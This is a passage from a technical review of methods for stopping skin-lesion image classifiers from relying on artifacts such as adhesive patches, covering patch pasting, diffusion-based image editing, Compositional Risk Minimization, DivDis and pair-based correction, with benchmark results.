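| The same, after dropping moles with real patches | 18.6% | 18.6% | – |
| Paste onto 48% of malignant images and over every real patch | 10.6% | 10.6% | – |

Pasting patches onto about 883 malignant images makes patches as common there as among benign images, so patch and diagnosis become independent. But pasted patches then appear only beside malignant lesions, and real patches only beside benign ones. A network that detects traces of pasting can therefore classify every image with a patch correctly without using the lesion. In a clinic, it would still classify a melanoma beside a real patch as benign, as it did before retraining.

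A test with pasted patches would not reveal the failure, because the test images would have the same traces of pasting as the training images. The classifier would recognize nearly all of the melanomas and seem to work. Anyone who trains on pasted patches therefore needs to test on a different kind of image, ideally photographs of real patches.

Pasting patches at equal rates into melanoma and mole images keeps the traces of pasting from indicating the class. However, the training data still contains moles with real patches, so a network that can tell real patches from pasted ones can keep its old shortcut for the real ones, which are the ones that matter in practice.

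The last two designs also close this gap. One drops the images of moles with real patches from training, which did not reduce performance when Rieger and colleagues tried it. Those 7,420 images can then be used to test whether the classifier ignores real patches, at least beside moles. The other design keeps all the images and covers each real patch with a slightly larger pasted one. It corrects only for the patch, because young skin remains linked to benign lesions. With either design, the network must generalize from pasted patches to real ones, which should be easier the more natural the pasted ones look.

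### Patches that cover the lesion

A patch pasted in a random position can hide the evidence that the classifier needs. Nauta and colleagues had to remove 27% of their malignant test images by hand for this reason. Removing images by hand is impractical in training, where the program may choose a new position every time it uses an image. An outline of the lesion would let the program reject bad positions automatically.

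If the program does not reject patches that cover most of the lesion, some training images labeled "malignant" will show little of the lesion. A network can reduce its loss on those images only by treating a patch near the center as a sign of cancer. Pasting patches at equal rates in both classes weakens this effect, but melanomas tend to be larger than moles, so randomly placed patches would overlap them more often.

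Discarding every image where the patch overlaps the lesion creates a different imbalance, because it removes large melanomas more often than small moles. Moving the patch to a free corner is better. Some lesions leave no room for a patch, so large lesions will still receive patches less often than small ones. Setting a separate pasting rate for each range of lesion sizes can compensate for this.

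### Editing with diffusion models

A diffusion model can draw an artifact with soft edges and lighting that matches the rest of the image. To train one, researchers add noise to images step by step, and a network learns to undo each step. The trained model can turn noise into new images or partly redraw an existing one.

Pérez-García, Bond-Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *RadEdit*, edited chest X-rays with a model trained on 487,680 images and their reports or labels. The method uses two masks, one for the region to change and one for the region to keep:

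1. Add noise to the X-ray and record what the program needs to restore it at each step.
2. Remove the noise again, with a text prompt that describes the desired image. The prompt has a strong influence only inside the edit mask.
3. After each step, put back the recorded version inside the keep mask.
4. Let the area outside both masks adjust freely, which avoids a hard border.

They used the edited images only for testing. One experiment concerned chest drains, which rarely appear in their data without a pneumothorax. The real test set had just 16 images with a drain and no pneumothorax, a near-empty group. They created more than 600 such images by erasing the pneumothorax and keeping the drain. In another experiment, they erased the signs of COVID-19 from images whose source was linked to the diagnosis. The table gives the percent accuracy of a classifier trained on the biased data and of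 one trained on more suitable data.

| Test images | Biased training | Better training |
|---|---|---|
| Pneumothorax, real images | 93.3 | 93.7 |
| Pneumothorax erased, drain kept | 17.9 | 81.7 |
| COVID-19, real images | 99.1 | 74.4 |
| Signs of COVID-19 erased | 5.5 | 76.0 |

The second classifier is a control, because it should also have done badly if the editing had left visible damage or failed to erase the disease. Its 12-point drop on the drain images could come from some remaining reliance on drains or from imperfect edits. The 16 real images offer a rough check, since the biased classifier should get only about three of them right if the edited images are representative.

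Pérez-García and colleagues also show that an earlier method, LANCE, which doesn't use masks, removed the chest drain along with the pneumothorax because the generator had learned to associate the two. The same problem would be worse for patches. A generator trained on ISIC has seen patches only beside moles, so asking it to add a patch to a melanoma could make the melanoma look more like a mole. The edited image would keep its melanoma label, and the classifier would learn to classify mole-like lesions as malignant.

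A keep mask over the lesion should prevent most of this. The lesion still won't be identical to the original, because RadEdit works on a compressed version of the image, and compression can leave slight traces everywhere. If someone edited only the malignant training images, those traces would mark them as malignant. Compressing and restoring all training images in the same way would avoid this.

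### Edits guided by an artifact classifier

In *Fast Diffusion-Based Counterfactuals for Shortcut Removal and Generation*, Weng, Pegios and colleagues (2023) add or remove artifacts without hand-drawn masks. A separate classifier detects the artifact, and its gradient steers the diffusion model toward an image with or without the artifact. The method compares the emerging image with the original and restricts further changes to the regions that differ most. They applied it to pacemakers and chest drains in X-rays and to rulers in ISIC 2018, again only to test classifiers.

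For rulers, they trained three classifiers on data in which 100%, 75% or 50% of the malignant images had a ruler. They tested each classifier on two sets of real images, one with the same proportions as its training data and one balanced. They then added or removed the ruler in the balanced set and measured the average change in each classifier's output.

| Malignant training images with a ruler | AUROC, same proportions | AUROC, balanced | Average change after editing |
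|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| 75% | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.09 |

The edits changed the output most for the classifier whose performance also dropped most on real images, which supports using the edits as a test. But they also changed the output of the classifier trained on balanced data by 0.09, so nearly half of the first classifier's 0.19 change may reflect ordinary sensitivity to edited images rather than a learned shortcut.

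Weng and colleagues suggest adding generated images to the training data but did not try it. They warn that the generator might change the disease along with the artifact. To reduce that risk, they trained the artifact detector for the medical images only on patients with the disease, so that its gradient could not point toward "healthy". The same precaution can't be used for patches, because no malignant image has one. A detector trained only on moles would not learn to distinguish benign from malignant, but its gradient would be untested on melanomas.

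### Generating the whole image

One could also generate images of melanomas with patches from scratch, but the generator would then have to produce a convincing cancer as well as a patch. *The (de)biasing effect of GAN-based augmentation methods on skin lesion images* (2022) points out that generative adversarial networks (GANs) learn the distribution of all their training images, including unwanted artifacts. A GAN trained in the usual way on ISIC's malignant images would therefore learn to produce rulers and hair but not patches, because it would have no examples of them.

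A generated image may look realistic but show the lesion incorrectly. *CRAFT* (Chung, El Darzi and colleagues, 2026) includes a generated melanoma without clear signs of the disease. The study tested several generators on photographs of 20 skin conditions by measuring how often a separate classifier recognized the intended condition. The classifier recognized it in 66.6% of real images, 44.9% of images from the best existing method and 52.0% of images from the study's own method, which was trained with feedback from medical image and text models. Adding the study's generated images to real training data improved classification, so imperfect images can still be useful. But the study does not concern artifacts, and a false sign of disease matters more when a group contains only generated images.

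Images of melanomas with patches can be made from real lesions, since ISIC already has thousands of malignant images. A program can keep the original pixels of the lesion and the surrounding skin, paste in a real patch, and use a diffusion model only to redraw the narrow strip where the patch meets the skin. If the program edits benign images in the same way, the redrawn strip carries no information about the diagnosis.

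## Benchmark experiments in which a group is deliberately removed

To test a method on a missing group without editing any test images, researchers can start with a dataset that contains every group, then remove one group from the training and validation sets but keep it in the test set.

CelebA closely parallels ISIC. Blond is the rarer class, like malignant, and being a man corresponds to having a patch. Once the blond men are removed from the training data, a classifier that outputs "not blond" for every man is correct for all the men in that data.

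Deleting the group creates only one gap, since the remaining photographs of men and women come from the same collection. In ISIC, images with patches probably also differ from those without in patient age, camera and lighting, so a method could succeed on these benchmarks and still fail on ISIC.

### What happens when one group is deleted

Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024), in *Compositional Risk Minimization*, ran this experiment on five datasets, deleting each group in turn. They also removed that group from the validation set used to choose training settings. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs. CRM is their own method, explained in the next part.

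| Deleted from training | ERM | Group DRO | CRM |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA: nothing | 52.0 | 91.0 | 89.0 |
| Non-blond women | 37.7 | 75.0 | 81.0 |
| Non-blond men | 86.7 | 72.7 | 85.0 |
| Blond women | 4.0 | 71.7 | 73.3 |
| Blond men | 27.7 | 51.7 | 88.0 |
| Waterbirds: nothing | 62.3 | 87.3 | 86.0 |
| Landbirds on land | 67.0 | 59.7 | 83.0 |
| Landbirds on water | 28.0 | 11.7 | 73.0 |
| Waterbirds on land | 38.3 | 67.0 | 83.7 |
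| Waterbirds on water | 38.7 | 31.0 | 75.0 |

Blond men appear in 1,387 (0.9%) of CelebA's 162,770 training images. Removing these images lowered Group DRO's result from 91.0% to 51.7%, but lowered CRM's by only one percentage point.

These figures are for the worst group, which may not be the group removed from training. When ERM was trained without blond men, they were almost certainly the worst group. ERM classified 96.0% of all test images correctly, so a group with 27.7% accuracy can make up at most 5.5% of them, and only blond men are that rare. CRM's accuracy was at least 88.0% in every group, including blond men.

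An empty group does not always lower worst-group accuracy. Deleting the non-blond men raised ERM's from 52.0% to 86.7%. Only 1,387 men remained, all blond, so the rule "man means blond" would have helped with very few training images. In ISIC, the rule "patch means benign" correctly classifies 43% of the training images, so training favors it much more strongly.

CRM's improvement came with lower overall accuracy. Without blond men in training, it classified 91.3% of all test images correctly, compared with 96.0% for ERM, so it made about twice as many mistakes. CRM treats all four groups as equally likely at test time, although blond men are rare. A clinic would have to decide how many more false alarms it would accept to find more melanomas in images with patches.

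### How Compositional Risk Minimization reaches a missing group

CRM assumes that the class and the artifact contribute separately to what an image looks like. Let $y$ be the diagnosis and $a$ the patch status. The assumed probability of an image $x$ within a group is

$$p(x \mid y, a) = \frac{1}{Z(y,a)} \exp\big(-E_1(x, y) - E_2(x, a)\big)$$

The energy $E_1$ is low when the image fits the diagnosis, and $E_2$ is low when it fits the patch status. For each group, $Z$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The energies can be arbitrarily complicated functions of the image, but no term depends on both diagnosis and patch status.

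This restriction makes it possible to calculate the fourth group from the other three. With $b$ for benign, $m$ for malignant, and 1 or 0 for with or without a patch,

$$\log p(x \mid m1) = \log p(x \mid m0) + \log p(x \mid b1) - \log p(x \mid b0) + \text{constant}$$

The energies for "benign" and "no patch" cancel, leaving those for "malignant" and "patch". In practice, CRM doesn't model the images themselves, which would be very hard. It trains a classifier in three steps:

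1. The network outputs four numbers for each image, one energy for each diagnosis and one for each patch status. It adds them in pairs and learns to predict which of the three filled groups the image belongs to.
2. From the training images, CRM calculates a correction for every group, including the missing one.
3. For a new image, it calculates the probabilities of all four groups, assuming that they are equally common. The probability of malignancy is the sum over the two malignant groups.

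Mahajan and colleagues also tried skipping the correction in step 2 and using the constants that the network had learned for the filled groups. Worst-group accuracy, averaged over the deleted groups, fell from 81.8% to 58.9% on CelebA and from 78.7% to 55.7% on Waterbirds.

Two simpler methods that adjust the outputs according to group frequencies came close to CRM on Waterbirds, averaging 75.5% and 77.3%. One of them beat CRM by almost six points when landbirds on water were missing. When blond men were missing, both scored about 55%.

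### Which groups are within reach

For two attributes, one can find the reachable groups by drawing a table and connecting filled cells that share a row or a column. Every combination of the rows and columns in a connected set is reachable. The three filled cells in the ISIC table are connected and cover both rows and both columns, so the fourth cell is reachable.

Two cells on a diagonal share neither a row nor a column, so training on them alone does not guarantee correct predictions for any other cell. Mahajan and colleagues prove that, in this case, some models of the assumed form fit the training groups perfectly but still get the missing ones wrong. The early COVID-19 X-ray collections described above come close to this case.

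Bissoto and colleagues defined 256 groups by combining seven artifacts with the diagnosis. Nine of these groups would be enough to extrapolate to the rest: benign without artifacts, malignant without artifacts, and benign with each artifact alone. This requires the stronger assumption that the artifacts do not interact with each other or with the diagnosis.

### Applying CRM to patches and lesions

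Additivity is fairly plausible for patches. The energies add up as required if one part of the image depends only on the diagnosis and another only on the patch status. A patch beside a lesion roughly meets this condition, but the condition fails if the patch covers part of the lesion or if a clinic uses larger bandages for larger lesions.

A short calculation shows what CRM would do with the ISIC groups. Let $d(x)$ be the energy for "benign" minus the energy for "malignant", so a higher value means a more suspicious image. If the network detects patches reliably, the adjusted log-odds of malignancy for an image with a patch are approximately

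$$d(x) - \log\big(\text{average of } e^{d} \text{ over the moles with patches}\big)$$

If a patch lowers $d$ by 5 beside every lesion, it lowers both terms by 5 and the shift cancels. The melanoma in the earlier example, which drops from 95% to 11% beside a patch, would return to 95%, as long as the children's moles look just as harmless as other moles.

Training also does less to teach CRM's network the shift. If an ordinary classifier gives a mole with a patch a 50% probability of malignancy, the loss strongly pushes that probability down. CRM's network can instead reduce the loss by recognizing the patch. Once its energies favor "patch" by 10 in log-odds, "malignant without patch" has a probability below 0.005%, and the loss has almost no further effect on the diagnosis score.

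The mathematical guarantee has two further conditions, and ISIC probably violates both. One is that every possible image has a nonzero probability in every group. An image with an obvious blue patch essentially never occurs in a group without patches, so the data do not determine how $d$ should vary among lesions beside patches. The network has to apply what it learned from lesions without patches. If a patch made the network represent all lesions similarly, $d$ would be nearly constant, and every lesion beside a patch would get about 50%.

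The other condition is that images within a group look the same in training and in use. CRM would infer what melanomas look like in the children's study, but a clinic would mostly see adults. If the children's moles looked so harmless that their average $e^d$ was a tenth of that for other moles, the correction would add 2.3 to the log-odds of every lesion with a patch. An adult mole that scored 20% without a patch would then score 71% with one. This error causes false alarms rather than missed cancers, but it could make the classifier useless for images with patches.

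CRM requires only labels for diagnosis and patch status, which are easy to obtain for ISIC, so it can be tried with little effort and without edited images or new photographs. The benchmarks used by Mahajan and colleagues contain faces, birds, pets, everyday objects and text, but no medical images.

### Training classifiers to disagree

*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) proposes another approach, DivDis, for cases where the labeled images are consistent with both a classifier that uses the lesion and one that uses the patch. DivDis trains both, then uses a little more information to choose between them.

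DivDis uses one network with several output layers, called heads, each of which acts as a separate classifier. It needs the labeled training images and a second set of unlabeled images from the setting where the classifier will be used. The objective is

$$\sum_i L(f_i) + \lambda_1 \sum_{i \neq j} I(f_i; f_j) + \lambda_2 \sum_i \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\hat{y}_i) \,\Vert\, p(y)\big)$$

The first term makes every head $f_i$ fit the labels. In the second, $I$ is the mutual information between two heads' outputs on the unlabeled images, which is zero when the outputs are independent. The third keeps each head's share of "malignant" outputs close to an expected value $p(y)$, which prevents a head from minimizing the second term by giving every image the same label.

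Rewarding the heads for giving different answers would work less well, because one head could learn to output the exact opposite of the other on the unlabeled images while both still used the same feature. Exact opposites are completely dependent under mutual information, so a mutual information penalty discourages this solution.

To choose a head, one labels the unlabeled images on which the heads' predictions differ most and keeps the head that classifies the most of them correctly. Lee and colleagues normally use two heads and 16 labels. One could also compare the heads' heat maps and reject a head whose map is concentrated on the artifact, which requires no new labels.

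"Diversify and Disambiguate: Learning from Underspecified Data" tests DivDis under complete correlation, where the artifact predicts the label in every training image. DivDis with 4 labels from the target setting did better than two fine-tuning methods with 128 labels. This result makes sense because fine-tuning has to change a network that already relies on the artifact, while DivDis only has to choose among the heads it has already trained. The paper also applies the method to chest X-rays and to Camelyon17, a collection of tissue slides from several hospitals. On Camelyon17, DivDis outperformed earlier methods that use unlabeled images.

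### Why the unlabeled images must contain the missing group

A perfect lesion classifier and a variant that outputs "benign" whenever it detects a patch differ only on melanomas with patches. If the unlabeled set contains no such melanomas, the two classifiers give the same output for every image in it, so the disagreement term provides no signal for separating them. The term may instead push the heads apart on difficult lesions without patches.

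A few melanomas with patches provide only a weak signal. The table gives the mutual information between two heads, calculated for these ideal classifiers on three unlabeled sets.

| Unlabeled images | Both heads use the lesion | One head uses the patch rule |
|---|---|---|
| All four groups equally common | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 1% melanomas with patches, 10% other melanomas | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| No melanomas with patches, 11% other melanomas | 0.35 | 0.35 |

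The two heads are harder to separate in ISIC than in a dataset where patch and diagnosis are completely correlated. With complete correlation, one head could use only the lesion and the other only the patch, and their outputs on balanced data would be independent, with zero mutual information. In ISIC, a head that used only the patch would misclassify the 8,062 moles that have no patch, so both heads have to use the lesion to some extent.

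*Agree to Disagree* (2022) introduces D-BAT, a related method that trains classifiers to agree on the training images and disagree on unlabeled images from a different distribution. The paper warns that a bad choice of unlabeled images can add a new shortcut. If they came from a clinic with a different camera, a second classifier could detect the camera and change its predictions on those images without learning anything new about lesions or patches.

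Choosing the head is also harder for skin cancer than one might expect from the small number of labels. Suppose 29% of a clinic's images show moles with patches and 1% show melanomas with patches. The invented classifier $h$ from the theory section misclassifies 8% of those moles and 22% of those melanomas, while its variant $h^*$ calls everything with a patch benign. They disagree on 2.3% of the images because $h$ raises a false alarm, and on 0.8% because $h^*$ misses a cancer. Among 16 labeled disagreements, about 12 would be moles, so $h^*$ would be the most accurate head even though it misses every melanoma with a patch.

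A fairer rule would be to label a random sample of the lesions that have patches and average the accuracy over the two diagnoses. $h$ would then score 85% and $h^*$ 50%. But at these rates the clinic would need about 150 labels to include five melanomas. It would be quicker to find melanomas with patches in the clinic's pathology records, and even five would nearly always be enough to show that $h$ detects more of them than $h^*$.

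### Correcting the network with pairs

In Waterbirds-100, every waterbird in the training images has a water background and every landbird has a land background, so two of the four groups are missing. CRM cannot extrapolate from the two remaining groups to the missing ones. Surner and colleagues used this dataset to test Invariance Pair Guidance, which supplies the missing information as pairs of images that differ only in the background.

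The method compares how each feature of the two images contributes to each class. If $z$ is the list of features and $W$ holds the weights of the final layer, feature $j$ contributes $R_{jk} = z_j W_{kj}$ to the score of class $k$. The corrective loss has two parts:

$$L_C = \text{average of } \lVert R - R' \rVert \text{ over the pairs} \;+\; \text{a penalty if different classes have similar } R$$

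The first part brings the contributions for the two images closer together. The second stops the network from treating all images alike to achieve this. The corrective step described earlier follows the gradient of $L_C$. If the network still classifies the two images differently in too many pairs, the method rescales the ordinary gradient to a fixed fraction of the corrective gradient's length, a tenth in the setting chosen for Waterbirds-100. Otherwise, it limits the ordinary gradient to twice the corrective gradient's length.

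When Surner and colleagues used the two losses without this scaling, worst-group accuracy was 33.1%, no better than ERM. The table gives worst-group accuracy in percent. In the reversed task, the network must recognize the background and ignore the bird. GALS, the best earlier method in their comparison, uses language to direct the network's attention to the right part of the image.

| Method | Waterbirds-100 | Reversed task |
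|---|---|---|
| ERM | 37.9 | 62.7 |
| GALS | 56.7 | 72.9 |
| Invariance Pair Guidance, 124 pairs | 86.3 | 86.7 |

Forty pairs gave 83.9%, and 1,208 pairs raised the result only to 87.0%. A small number of pairs can therefore correct the network if they are good.

The pairs include groups that were absent from training, although Surner and colleagues present the result as extrapolation to unseen groups. To make a pair, they pasted a waterbird onto a land background, a combination missing from the training set. The Waterbirds dataset was also made by pasting birds onto backgrounds, so the edited images look just like the test images. A melanoma image with a patch pasted beside the lesion would look less like a real photograph.

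They also chose the final model by worst-group accuracy on the official validation set, which includes the missing groups. ISIC has no such validation images. With other settings, worst-group accuracy was between 78% and 81%, so this choice explains a few points but not the large lead over ERM.

Imperfect pairs are less effective. In an experiment with colored digits, the network reached 72.8% accuracy when each pair showed the same digit in two colors, 67.2% when the pairs used similar but different digits, and 62.6% when they used random examples of the same digit. On CelebA, where an image generator changed the person's gender, worst-group accuracy was 74.7%, compared with 88.9% for Group DRO. No group was missing in that test, so Group DRO could use the real photographs of blond men.

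None of these experiments restricts the pairs to one class. An easy test on Waterbirds-100 would be to use only pairs of landbirds and measure accuracy on waterbirds over land. This would show whether a network that learns to ignore the background for one class also ignores it for the other. Every correction based only on moles depends on that being true.

### Many classes and many missing groups

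*Change is Hard*, a 2023 benchmark study by Yang, Zhang and colleagues, includes a larger problem of this kind, NICO++, which has 60 object classes in 6 settings, for a total of 360 groups. Following that study's procedure, Mahajan and colleagues trained without the 23 groups that had fewer than 75 images, which left 337. They also removed those 23 groups from the validation set.

No method clearly solved this problem. Worst-group accuracy was 35.3% for ERM, 36.7% for Group DRO and 40.3% for CRM (standard error 4.3 points). Two other methods scored exactly 33% in all three runs, which suggests that the worst group had very few test images, perhaps three. The worst group may not be one of the 23 missing ones. The average accuracy of these methods was about 85%, so the worst-group result is weak evidence of how well they handle missing groups in general.

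### Comparing the methods

The accuracies below are for the worst group in the test set. CRM's accuracy on the missing group is at least the figure shown. The last row comes from a harder dataset with two missing groups, but its method was also given edited images of both groups.

| Method | Extra information | Tests on medical images | Result with missing groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | None | Yes, including ISIC | 27.7% without blond men, 38.3% without waterbirds on land |
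| Group DRO | Group labels | Yes, including ISIC | 51.7% and 67.0% |
| CRM | Group labels | None in its paper | 88.0% and 83.7% |
| DivDis | Unlabeled images that include the missing groups, and a few labels | Chest X-rays and tissue slides | Better with 4 labels than two fine-tuning methods with 128 |
| Invariance Pair Guidance | Pairs that differ only in the artifact | None in its paper | 86.3% on Waterbirds-100 |

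The same design would work on skin lesions with rulers, which occur with both diagnoses, but not with patches. By the rough count of Rieger and colleagues, their download contains about 300 malignant images with a ruler. Deleting these from training would leave only benign ruler images, just as all patch images are benign now. The deleted images would form a test set of real melanomas beside an artifact the network had seen only with moles. With 300 images, an accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 2.3 percentage points, precise enough to distinguish most of the methods in the table.

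Such an experiment could also check the pasting test by pasting rulers onto malignant images that have none and comparing the classifier's sensitivity on these with its sensitivity on the images with real rulers. If the two sensitivities were similar, the 0.191 that Nauta and colleagues measured with pasted patches would be a more credible estimate for real patches.
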